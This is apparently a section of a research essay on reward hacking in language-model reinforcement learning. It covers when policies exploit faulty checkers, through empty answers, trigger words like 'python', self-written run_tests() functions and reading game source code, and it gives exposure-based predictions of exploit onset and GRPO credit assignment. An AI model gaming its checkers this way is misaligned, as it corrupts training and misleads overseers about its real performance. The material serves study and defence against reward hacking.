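In the experiments of *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), the most common exploit was an empty response. The policy was a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and a language model with 30 billion parameters checked each response against the reference answer. The researchers trained the policy ten times on 500 competition mathematics problems, with a different random seed and 8,000 responses in each run. In five of the ten runs, the policy collapsed, mostly to empty responses, which the checker accepted as correct. Across these runs and a second set on school word problems, 88% of the wrong responses that the checker accepted were empty.

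The policy could do this without any information about the checker. A weak model sometimes stops before writing anything, and if that earns a reward on problems it can hardly ever solve, those problems are like the unsolvable problem in the table above. A larger policy with 7 billion parameters solved more problems and exploited the same checker less, but it still received between 96 and 191 rewards for wrong responses in each of three runs.

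A tester would routinely try an empty input, but might not try some of the more ordinary inputs that checkers wrongly accept. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of mathematics checkers in which one configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A policy often makes this common arithmetic mistake by accident, but someone looking for a security breach has little reason to test it, because an almost correct number gives them no control over anything. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that similarly accepted wrong sums if they were close enough to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave, and the policy stopped improving well short of the accuracy it reached with a sound checker.

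Listing imagined attacks is thus a poor way to look for the faults that a policy will reach, because the list will tend to contain clever inputs, while the policy's own output is full of truncated, repetitive and slightly wrong ones. Sampling a few thousand responses from the starting policy and inspecting by hand those that the checker accepts would find fault A almost immediately. This would almost certainly miss faults B and C, but so would a training run of similar length, as long as no reward during the run favours one of B's two choices.

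### Inputs that only a code reader finds

The opposite case is an input that is easy to work out from the code but that nobody would otherwise write. A policy may never produce such an input, even if a searcher can find it easily. Fault C is an extreme example, and *AdvJudge-Zero* reports a milder one. A dedicated search had found strings that made another language-model checker accept wrong answers. When the researchers trained the 0.5-billion-parameter policy against that checker, it did not discover the weakness and did not collapse. Gupta and Joshi report a comparable result for eight biases that researchers had planted in a checker, two of which the policy never exploited.

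This changes when the policy is an agent that can open files. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a set of text games and a simulated file system containing planted exploits. In one game, Wordle, the player guesses a secret five-letter word and learns which letters are right. The researchers had altered the program to fill up any shorter guess with letters from the secret word. The rules require five-letter guesses, so a player who follows them never triggers the fault. In a published transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened the source file, noticed the padding, and worked out that guessing a single letter would expose the rest of the word. It didn't matter that one-letter guesses are rare in normal play, because the model worked out the input from the code, as a person would. Across twelve models and five games, the models exploited planted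 bugs of this kind in about 35% of the runs.

The number of steps still matters to such agents. In another experiment, the researchers hid a file with the secret word at six levels of difficulty. The prompt stated the file's location at the easiest level, and the agent had to list the files in its own folder at the next. At the hardest, it had to search a crowded directory tree and decrypt what it found. The share of runs with an exploit fell steadily as the difficulty rose. Two models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, always read the file when the prompt gave its location and never did when they had to look for it. Each extra step gives the agent another point at which it may go on with the game instead, although we can't tell from this experiment whether the agents failed to find the file or chose not to look.

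When agents played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, the first exploit often came only after several games, but the agent almost always repeated it from then on. The models' parameters weren't updated between games, so the repetition came from the record of earlier games in the agent's context. That record had an effect on reach similar to a reward's, because it turned a discovery that took several games into the normal way to play. If a team trains an agent in long sessions like these, one lucky find could produce many rewarded exploits before the first parameter update.

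### Attack knowledge from pretraining

Someone might object that the contrast between a person who reasons and a policy that finds faults by chance is out of date. Language models learn from vast amounts of text, which surely includes security manuals, exploit reports, and forum posts about cheating automatic graders. On this view, a policy starts with much of what human attackers have written down, and few faults stay unlikely to be found for long.

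The clearest evidence comes from EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which describes djinn, a testbed with about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with a checker vulnerable to it, plus one secure checker for comparison. Some exploits are trivial, such as adding a particular string as a comment. Others are hard for the best open models. In one of these, the checker gives the submitted program the same input objects it uses to compute the expected outputs, so the program can alter those objects. Hints in the problem descriptions, disguised as specifications or error messages, make it possible in principle to deduce each exploit.

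The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions, and tried many variations of reinforcement learning. Unless the prompt explicitly asked for exploits, the models learned them very slowly or not at all. In one run that EleutherAI shows, the gap between the faulty checker's scores and the secure checker's grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even that gap overstates the cheating, since many of the supposed exploits were genuine attempts with bugs that the tests had missed.

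To test whether this was due to a lack of knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the cases, but Qwen fell below 5%. The two models were about equally able to find exploits, but Qwen was much less likely to use them without being asked. Reinforcement learning acts on what the policy actually writes, so training had few exploits to reward in Qwen's output.

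This answers the objection for some models, but the objection still holds for others. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a large set of programming tasks with exploitable checkers, and both models reliably learned to cheat. On unfamiliar tasks, they sometimes did not use shortcuts that the researchers thought obvious. The slow runs on djinn and the experiments in which six out of eight stayed honest used much smaller models, so there is little reason to expect the same restraint from a stronger one.

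Knowledge from pretraining also weakens the pᵏ argument, which assumes that the policy makes each choice by accident. Suppose 1 response in 10,000 deliberately tries to confuse the checker with odd combinations, and 1 in 20 of those attempts combines number words with a repeated answer line. Fault B's trigger then appears this way in 1 response in 200,000, five times as often as by accident. Even a very small tendency to experiment would therefore account for most of the triggers, and a team would find that tendency hard to measure. EleutherAI tried to estimate such small probabilities by importance sampling, which draws responses from a source in which the exploit is common and then corrects for the difference. Early in training, the estimates were not a good measure of the exploit's actual probability.

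General knowledge doesn't reveal a trigger that is specific to one checker, such as the twelve letters of fault C, which appear in no manual. But it can lead an agent to look for the source file. If the file is readable, the agent can trigger fault C by opening it and copying the string, and neither step is improbable for an agent that routinely reads code.

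## How many attempts an exploit takes

Someone who has read the invented checker's source code can exploit any of its three faults in one attempt. A training run has to find an exploit by sampling, and finding it once rarely changes how the policy behaves. Two counts therefore matter: how many responses the policy writes before the checker first accepts an exploit, and how many accepted exploits it takes before the policy uses the exploit regularly. The first can be calculated with probability theory, but the second depends on the details of training, so it has to be measured in experiments.

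### The wait for the first exploit

Suppose a response triggers a fault with probability p. It then misses with probability 1 − p, and N independent responses all miss with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one of them hits is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

The invented team trains for 300 steps and samples 256 responses at each step, so N = 76,800.

| Fault | Propensity | Expected exploits per step | Chance of at least one in the run | Responses needed for an even chance |
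|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (empty answer) | 1 in 100 | 2.56 | practically certain | 69 |
| B (number words and a repeated answer line) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000256 | 7.4% | 693,000 |
| C (secret string) | 1 in 95 quadrillion | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 in 10¹³ | 66 quadrillion |

Fault A has a 92% chance of appearing in the first step. The team would need about nine full runs for an even chance of seeing fault B, and 39 for a 95% chance. An even chance of seeing fault C would take about 860 billion runs.

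When p is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), where Np is the expected number of exploits in the run. The result is therefore almost the same whether all prompts have the same propensity or a few prompts account for most of the total.

The figure for fault C assumes that the policy draws its twelve letters uniformly at random, which no language model does. Models write in word fragments, and they learned from text in which some strings are common and most never occur. If the programmer had chosen the first twelve letters of the alphabet, a policy without any information about the string might write it once in, say, 10 million responses. The chance of finding the fault during the run would then be about 0.8%, roughly ten billion times higher than in the table. A policy would probably write a random string even less often than the table assumes, because models seldom write gibberish.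 A team can therefore learn little about its risk by counting the possible strings, unless somebody generated the string at random.

### Why one exploit is not enough

Suppose fault B's combination appears at step 100. The checker accepts it, and the training process makes that response more likely. If the update doubled the combination's probability, the next example would still take almost 2,000 steps to appear on average, and the run would end long before that. Even if the update made the combination a hundred times more likely, which is a lot to expect from one response in 256, the average wait would be 39 steps. Each update during that wait would also change the policy and could undo the gain.

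Fault A supplies two or three examples at every step, so each small change builds on the last. The second count therefore depends on the rate at which exploits earn rewards. A fault's exposure is this rate at the start of training, calculated by multiplying the propensity by the share of responses triggering the fault that the checker accepts and by the number of responses per step. The invented checker accepts every response that triggers a fault, so the table's third column gives the exposures. When a language model does the checking, it may accept a string on one problem and reject it on the next, so the acceptance rate can matter as much as the propensity.

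### Predicting the first exploit

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which exploit a policy will adopt first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with integer answers. Each run had 300 steps of 256 responses, the same size as the invented run. Seven language models were used in turn as the checker, whose verdict was the only reward. They tracked 14 patterns of non-answer that earlier work had collected as ways to fool such checkers, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and a fake system notice that all checks must return "yes".

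To measure acceptance rates, the researchers tested each checker on 471 problems. They submitted the same string every time for each pattern except gibberish, which used fresh random characters. Some checkers accepted certain patterns on most problems, while xVerify accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of them.

Propensity was harder to study because the model wrote these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The exposure would have stayed below 0.03 even with a checker that accepted all of them. Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these with the patterns. They trained three versions of the model, rotating each pattern's share of the examples among 0.3%, 1.2% and 4%. A pattern's propensity thus changed between versions while a given checker's acceptance rate for it stayed the same,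 which let the experiment separate the effects of the two factors.

Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice. The researchers recorded a pattern's onset when its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This threshold is fairly low, but patterns that met it often went on to make up most of the output.

Of the 36 main runs, 33 used the seeded models and three used a control model without seeded patterns. Onsets occurred in 12 of the seeded runs and in none of the control runs. In all 12, the first pattern to reach onset had the highest exposure, which is the product of acceptance rate and propensity. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs, the highest propensity in only two, and neither in five.

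The acceptance rate did much better at the easier task of separating the patterns that the policy came to exploit from the rest. In the 24 runs with the four main checkers, it ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure and 84.7% for propensity. An audit of the checker alone can therefore rule out many patterns. Such an audit's mistakes come from strings that the checker often accepts but the policy seldom writes.

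A checker's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. In a balanced test, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B was right 97.9% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model other researchers had built it from, was right 93.3% of the time. Yet on hard problems the policy exploited the more accurate checker in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate checker accepted the lone "{" on 63% of the problems, compared with 13% for the other.

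Seeding all 14 patterns at once replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is far more contamination than a real training set is likely to have. The researchers therefore added six runs that each seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure favoured one pattern and a single factor favoured the other. The first run of each kind gave the following results.

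| Run | Pattern | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Exposure | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boast of an "advanced algorithm" | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | step 60 |
| 1 | "Correct", with a vague appeal to theorems | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | none |
| 2 | Lone "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | step 50 |
| 3 | "Correct", with a vague appeal to theorems | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
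| 3 | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | none |

In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure came first. Each of these runs had its own starting policy, whereas the 12 main runs shared three and so are not 12 independent confirmations. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern came first for all nine starting policies, while the acceptance rate alone did so for two.

### How many rewards an onset takes

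If an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewards before it spreads, doubling its exposure should halve the time to onset. Lyu and colleagues found almost exactly this in their 12 main runs, where the onset step was proportional to exposure to the power −1.03. By onset, the exploits had earned between 234 and 804 rewards. In a separate test, with a checker built to accept any answer outside the usual answer box, onset came at step 150, after the checker had accepted about 300 such responses.

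Their fitted curve predicts onset at about step 281 / (exposure^1.03). For fault A, which has an exposure of 2.56, that is around step 107, with a range of 57 to 200 under the margin of error they used for their own predictions. This is only a rough guide for a different policy and checker. Even in their own six extra runs, onset came at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, though always within the margin.

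No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 reached onset in the main runs. This number partly reflects the length of the runs, so it doesn't establish a safety limit. According to the curve, a pattern with an exposure of 0.5 would reach onset around step 575, after a 300-step run has ended. Nobody has tested whether the curve extends that far. The seeded patterns tended to fade unless the checker accepted them, so a pattern that earns few rewards could disappear before it collects enough to reach onset.

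Exposure also did not predict onsets on easy problems. The researchers classed a problem as hard if the untrained model solved it once or twice in eight tries, and as easy if it solved it five to seven times. All the onsets occurred on the hard set, and even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 had no onset on the easy set. This is probably because a reward counts for more when the other responses to the same prompt fail. The two sets also came from different mixes of sources, but the researchers found the same difference in acceptance between hard and easy problems within a single source.

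A later pattern sometimes replaces the first one. In the second run of the table, "Thought process:" reached onset ten steps after the lone "{" and had replaced it by the end of the run. Six runs had a later onset of this kind, and in each the later pattern had the higher acceptance rate. Once the first exploit fills most of the responses, an alternative becomes more common only if the checker accepts it more often and the policy still writes it occasionally. Starting exposure cannot predict this second stage. The second stage also matters to anyone who plans to patch the first exploit and continue training.

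All of this evidence comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on one kind of problem, with 14 patterns that the researchers knew in advance. Seeding gave the policy propensities it didn't have naturally, so the study shows what happens once a policy produces an exploit at a certain rate, but not how the policy comes to produce it at that rate. A larger model might also find exploits outside those 14 patterns.

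### When the same starting point leads to different onsets

*SimHack* seems to contradict these results, since its main finding is that the initial rate of exploits doesn't determine when they take over. It draws on 325 training runs, with more than 19.3 million responses, in which two sizes of Qwen3 wrote programs for problems from LeetCode, a coding practice site. In most runs, the prompt included a note that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but not the function itself. If the model wrote its own run_tests(), the checker also ran that version and gave full reward if it passed. A model could therefore earn full reward with a wrong program and a test that always passed.

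*SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which half of the responses contain an exploit, a much stricter threshold than a rise of five points. The same starting policy reached onset at very different times depending on the order of the problems, the number of responses per problem and the learning rate (the size of each update). Onset also varied by chance between runs of the same recipe. When the researchers used five runs to predict the median onset of five more, they were off by 24% on average.

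Their alternative is a simulator with no language model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct response, an exploit and anything else. At each step it draws responses from these probabilities, finds which ones score above the average for their problem, and shifts the probabilities accordingly, including those of other problems. The researchers fitted the size of these shifts to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The simulator then predicted the median onset for eight recipes with the 4-billion-parameter model to within 11% on average. They also used it to choose four new problem orders. In real training, onset came 97% later with these than with four ordinary orders. This comparison somewhat favors the simulator's orders, because one of the ordinary orders deliberately put the problems most prone to exploits first.

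The two studies make different comparisons, so their results don't really conflict. Exposure ranks the exploits that compete within one run, where the learning rate and the order of problems are the same for all of them, while *SimHack* compares runs in which these vary. Their results mostly agree where they overlap. Sampling more responses per problem raises exposure, and in *SimHack* it could make onset earlier. Starting with the easy problems also made onset earlier, possibly because that leaves the hard ones together at the end, where exploits have few correct answers to compete with.

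The closest thing to a conflict comes from a second loophole in *SimHack*, which let a program earn full reward by passing only the examples printed in the prompt. Many of the programs that did so were real attempts to solve the problem but had bugs. Programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer at first, so ranking by exposure would have placed them low, yet they came to dominate. This may be another later takeover, since hard-coding passes the examples almost every time, while a buggy attempt passes them only by luck.

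*SimHack* does rule out using 1.92 as a general threshold, which could be badly wrong for cases like the run_tests() loophole. Before training, Qwen3-4B tried to replace the test function in only 0.09% of its responses. With 256 responses per step, its exposure was at most 0.23, and the curve from the mathematics runs would put the onset near step 1,280. Instead, the model was exploiting the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training at step 200, it was cheating on about 79% of the test problems.

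A higher learning rate is one possible explanation. The LeetCode runs used 7 × 10⁻⁵ and the mathematics runs 10⁻⁶, although these rates aren't directly comparable because the LeetCode runs adjusted only a small set of added parameters. In a *SimHack* recipe with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, exploits probably never reached half of the responses. That would explain why its predicted and actual median onsets agree exactly, since the researchers recorded the last step as the onset in such cases. The programming task and the larger model could also have contributed.

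Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses per starting policy and set of problems. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 responses, its propensity is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, since (1 − 0.00075)⁴⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This sample was large enough to find every pattern that could win in their runs. An audit of the same size would contain only three or four attempts at the run_tests() loophole on average, and would miss it about 3% of the time. A team that saw three exploits in 4,000 responses might dismiss them as noise.

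### How long a person takes

The best figures on human effort concern zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws with no public fix yet. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied the records of a private group that finds such flaws and writes exploits for them. For 159 exploits, they could calculate the time from finding the flaw to having a fully working exploit. The median was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less, 71% took 31 days or less, and 10% took more than 90.

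These numbers leave out the search for the flaw, which generally takes longer, according to people in the field. They also measure calendar time rather than hours of work, since a half-finished exploit might be set aside until a customer asked for it. Experts who kept attacking the same kind of software could reuse parts of earlier exploits, which probably shortened the times. In a talk also titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon (2017) warned that the results apply only to similar collections, and a skilled professional group is hardly typical of attackers in general.

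The training run takes less time than a person does. A run of 76,800 responses took Lyu and colleagues 4.8 hours on average with a single graphics card, or about four responses per second. Most of a person's effort over the 22 days goes into understanding the flaw and making the exploit reliable, rather than submitting inputs to the target, and failed attempts on a private copy waste only time. The two slowest exploits in the records took about two years and two and a half years because of reliability problems, and one of them kept working in the laboratory but not outside it. A person needs one input that works on the real target, which can be much harder to make than one that worked once.

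Once a human attacker has found such an input, they can stop searching, save it, and resend the same bytes for as long as the flaw remains. Ablon and Bogart estimated that a zero-day exploit and its underlying vulnerability survive for 6.9 years on average after initial discovery. Even an attacker who works only by sending queries keeps what they have learned. In Vaudenay's attack, for example, the attacker doesn't need to recover the same byte twice.

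Training usually uses each response for one or two updates and then discards it. A successful exploit slightly raises the probability that the policy will write something similar, but the policy has to produce it again by sampling before training can reinforce it further. This is why the mathematics runs needed hundreds of rewarded exploits when a person needs one. A forged certificate does its damage the first time a browser accepts it, whereas a single wrong reward among 76,800 barely changes the policy.

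The difference shrinks once a successful response is saved. An agent that can review its earlier sessions may repeat an exploit, as the Wordle players did. Some teams also collect the responses that a checker accepts and fine-tune a model on them, so training can use one exploit many times. The few cheating solutions in the Countdown experiments entered training this way.

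## How success is traced to its cause

Suppose the invented checker accepts a wrong response of 600 tokens. The response opens with a polite phrase, works through the problem, and then gives a number in words on two answer lines, which triggers fault B. A person can find out why it passed by resubmitting it with one change at a time. The checker still accepts the response without the polite phrase or without the working, but rejects it if the number is in digits or if one answer line is missing. After these four submissions, the person knows that the exploit consists only of writing the number in words and using two answer lines.

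The training process never runs this test. It receives a reward of 1 for the whole response and raises the probability of every token in it, including the polite phrase. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of a long sequence caused the reward. How a training method handles this problem affects whether a policy learns only the trigger or a whole way of writing, and some ways of writing ruin the policy's ability to solve the problems.

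### One advantage for every token

Many teams train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For a group of responses to the same prompt, with scores r₁, r₂ and so on, every token in response i receives the advantage

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

The numerator is the difference between a score and the group's average. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the group's scores vary. Dividing by it makes a success count for more when successes are rare.

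In a group of eight responses with one accepted, the mean reward is 0.125, so the accepted response lies 0.875 above the mean and each of the others 0.125 below. The squared differences add up to 0.875. Dividing this sum by 7, one less than the group size, gives a variance of 0.125, and the square root of that is the sample standard deviation, 0.354. The accepted response has an advantage of 0.875/0.354, or about 2.47.

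| Accepted, out of 8 | Advantage of an accepted response | Advantage of a rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

In a group of eight responses, a lone success gets an advantage of 2.47, more than four times the 0.54 that each success gets when six succeed. (These figures would be 2.65 and 0.58 if the standard deviation were calculated by dividing by 8 instead of 7.) This fits the finding that exploits spread only on hard problems. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage only compares a response with others to the same prompt. An empty answer that passes when seven honest attempts fail therefore gets the same advantage as an excellent solution would.

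If all eight scores are equal, every numerator is zero and the group provides no training signal. *DAPO* (2025) describes a variant of GRPO that discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only groups with mixed scores. This saves computation, but it also discards most of the groups in which a faulty checker had no effect. On a problem that the invented policy never solves, about 92% of the groups contain no empty answer, so they score all zeros and are discarded. The remaining groups for that problem have mixed scores only because of fault A.

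The training process can separate the trigger from the decoration because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Suppose the eight responses are equally long and all begin with the same polite phrase. The phrase receives 2.47 once and −0.35 seven times, and these cancel out. If only the accepted response contains the phrase, it gets the full 2.47, even if it had nothing to do with the acceptance. Over many groups, a phrase that is equally common in accepted and rejected responses gains nothing, but one that usually accompanies the trigger keeps gaining, because the training process compares responses that differ in hundreds of ways at once instead of changing one feature at a time.

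The GRPO objective in *DeepSeekMath* also divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so a token in a 5-token response gets a hundred times the weight of one in a 500-token response with the same advantage. When an almost empty response passes, its whole contribution to the update falls on the few tokens that made it empty.

### Attempts at finer credit

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that most training methods for language models give every token in a response the same signal. This becomes cruder as responses get longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) cites a set-up where agents took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Under a uniform signal, one wrong command in the third turn of such a task gets the same penalty as dozens of correct ones after it.

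Zhang surveys 56 methods that try to do better. He defines the credit of a token, a reasoning step or a command as the expected difference in reward between what the model did and some alternative, starting from the same state. This is close to the attacker's test. The main difference is that the policy normally writes a new continuation after each swap, whereas the attacker leaves the rest of the input unchanged.

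That difference has an odd consequence for fault B. *OPPO* (2026) describes the ideal credit of a token as the change it makes to the expected reward. For a problem that the policy can't solve, and leaving fault A aside, the expected reward is one in a million before the response begins. It rises to one in a thousand once the policy has written the answer in words, since only the repeated line is missing, and to 1 when that line appears. The number words therefore get a credit of about 0.001 and the repeated line about 0.999, although the exploit needs both. Perfect credit in this sense would measure how much each choice raised the expected reward, but a person who wanted the checker's actual rule would still have to run the attacker's test.

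Practical methods only approximate the ideal. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step with a second model and giving each token the sum of the normalised scores from the steps still to come. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists methods that cut a response into segments and give each its own advantage. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) weight each token by how far the update at its position points towards a higher reward-model score, and report better results than GRPO in all four settings they tried. These methods don't make the reward more accurate, so if the checker has a fault, more precise credit should help the policy find the trigger sooner.

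For agents, a fair swap also requires restoring the files, servers and hidden settings as they were before the action. Zhang proves that without this, it may be impossible to tell from a text log whether an action helped or harmed. For example, suppose an agent restarts a server exactly when it is overloaded, and every session succeeds, but the log doesn't record the load. The overloaded sessions might have failed without the restart, or they might have been fine without it and a restart would have ruined the others, and the log would be the same in either case. An attacker with a private copy of the target avoids this problem by saving a snapshot of the machine and returning to it before every test.

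### Rewarding a single word

Egashira and colleagues show most clearly what a policy learns when every token shares the credit. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a computer can grade these exactly, they could add faults to a sound checker and still measure true accuracy at every step. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps. Each step used 256 responses, four to each of 64 problems, and no problem repeated. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems.

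| Checker used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Sound checker | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts wrong answers that are less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random acceptance let through half of all wrong answers but did surprisingly little harm. A coin toss doesn't favour any feature of a response, so its effects cancel over many groups, as the polite phrase's did. The effect of the two words doesn't cancel, because they favour the same feature every time.

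With "Certainly", the policies mostly put the word at the start and then solved the problem as usual. Accuracy rose at first, since a response with the word was at least as likely to be correct as one without it. Once nearly every response contained the word, nearly every group scored all ones, so the advantages vanished. Accuracy then stayed at the level it had reached, well below that of policies trained with the sound checker.

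In the runs with "python", the policies adopted a whole code-writing style along with the word. On the sum above, a response in this style gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. By the time this style had taken over, every response scored 1, so the scores did not favour a return to arithmetic. A person who had found this fault would have kept the working and added the word somewhere unobtrusive.

The starting policy mattered here too. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already tuned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training and learned as if the checker had been sound. When the checker accepted "python" only 80% of the time, accuracy no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policies stopped exploiting the fault.

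The number of wrong answers a checker accepted did not predict how much damage it did. The researchers restricted the checker that tolerated near misses to errors on one side of the correct answer, either too high or too low. The restricted version accepted strictly fewer wrong answers but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. When errors were allowed on both sides, the pushes towards high and low answers presumably balanced each other, whereas the one-sided version kept pushing the model in the same direction.

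Egashira and colleagues then used the sound checker for some of the steps. Using it at one step in ten was mostly enough to get past the plateaus, but the "python" runs still collapsed at that rate and needed it at every second step. In most cases, the policy kept the trigger even when accuracy recovered, and learned to combine it with correct working. This is to be expected, because the sound checker ignored the trigger and the faulty one rewarded it, so dropping it never raised the score.

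Random errors caused delay, near misses and "Certainly" caused plateaus, and "python" caused collapse. This main pattern also appeared with two other training algorithms, three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. All of these results concern one kind of arithmetic and faults that the researchers introduced deliberately.

### Conditional advantage

To explain why one word was so much worse than another, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

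C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A\*(y), summed over the responses y in Sₜ.

Sₜ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and A\* is the advantage each would have had under a sound checker. C is positive when responses with the trigger are better than average and negative when they are worse. For example, suppose two of eight responses are correct. Each correct response has a true advantage of 1.62, and each wrong one has −0.54. If the trigger appears in both correct responses and one wrong one, C is (1.62 + 1.62 − 0.54)/3, or 0.90. If it appears only in wrong responses, C is −0.54.

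Before training, the researchers sampled 10,240 responses from OLMo and picked three-word phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them. They trained a separate policy for each of about 60 phrases, with a checker that accepted any response containing that phrase. Four of these runs illustrate the possible combinations.

| Trigger | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the policy learned |
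|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | to use the phrase at each addition, with correct working |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | to repeat the instructions over and over |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | to use the phrase in correct working |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | to solve the problem without the phrase |

A frequent trigger with a positive conditional advantage leads to a plateau, because the policy learns correct working along with the phrase and then stops improving. A frequent trigger with a negative conditional advantage leads to collapse. A rare trigger with a positive advantage can still spread, even when the fault contributes little, because it appears with correct answers, which earn reward. A rare trigger with a negative advantage tends to disappear. The checker rewards it each time it occurs, but the policy is also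 getting better at the sums, and correct answers are displacing the style the phrase belongs to.

"Rare" means about 5% in this experiment, five times the starting rate of fault A. An empty answer is never correct, so fault A has a negative conditional advantage on problems that the invented policy sometimes solves, and it should tend to fade there. On problems that the policy never solves, every true score is 0, so every true advantage is also 0, and no correct answers can displace the empty ones. An average over all problems would hide this difference, so teams should measure conditional advantage separately for hard problems. The measurement requires correct labels for a few thousand responses, which are easy to get for sums but expensive for many other tasks.

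### When the checker rejects correct answers

False negatives mostly delayed training in the same experiments. One checker rejected correct answers that contained the code for a displayed formula, which the models normally learn to include on these problems. The policies stopped including it and reached 85.2% and 93.0%, almost the same as with a sound checker. The opposite rule, which rejected correct answers without the code, did not noticeably hurt Qwen but left OLMo at 84.6%. With a fault of this kind, the policy can still earn the reward by giving a correct answer in another form, and training reinforces that form because it scores above the group's average.

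The most extreme version rejected every correct answer in English. The checker used langdetect, a public software library that guesses the language of a text. At the start, almost every correct answer failed, so the policies had very little to learn from. When only one response in a group of four passed, it received an advantage of 1.5. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, as the rule seemed to require. OLMo kept writing in English but inserted repeated English words into its responses, and langdetect then no longer classified them as English.

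A person would be unlikely to try to disguise English by adding more English. Someone who discovered the trick by accident would probably remove words until langdetect labeled the text as English again, and so learn how much repetition it needs. OLMo's prompt contained neither langdetect's code nor any information about how it works. The repetitions scored higher than the other responses, and training made them more common. In this case the arithmetic answers were correct, so the exploit only got around the language rule.

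When the researchers combined this rule with the fault that accepted "Certainly", the two models diverged further. Qwen switched to Chinese, which stopped it from writing "Certainly", and it was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely. This difference came from how each model had first learned to get past the language rule.

### Credit that spreads between prompts

A policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update on one prompt changes its answers to others. Li and colleagues studied this effect in a model with about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. The model had to solve 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, by writing two digits. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong answer. The researchers varied only how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer,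 from one to all 64, so the checker's false-positive rate never changed.

The exploit share is the fraction of the probability of accepted answers that belongs to the wrong one, averaged over the problems. It started at about 13% because the model had been taught some of the wrong answers beforehand. Under the filter result, which describes the optimum of training with a penalty, it would stay there. In the main runs, which had no penalty, it fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and ended at 16% when all 64 problems shared one. True accuracy was 97% with separate wrong answers and 84% with a shared one.

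Suppose the shared wrong answer is 61, and the checker accepts it only on 2 × 3. The model occasionally writes 61 on the other 63 problems, where it scores 0. That is below the average for those problems, so each of those updates makes 61 less likely. Since the parameters are shared, the model also becomes less likely to write 61 on 2 × 3, where it would be rewarded. Updates from 2 × 3 make 61 more likely and updates from the other 63 problems make it less likely, each in proportion to how often the model writes 61 on that problem. If the checker accepts 61 on every problem, updates from all 64 make it more likely.

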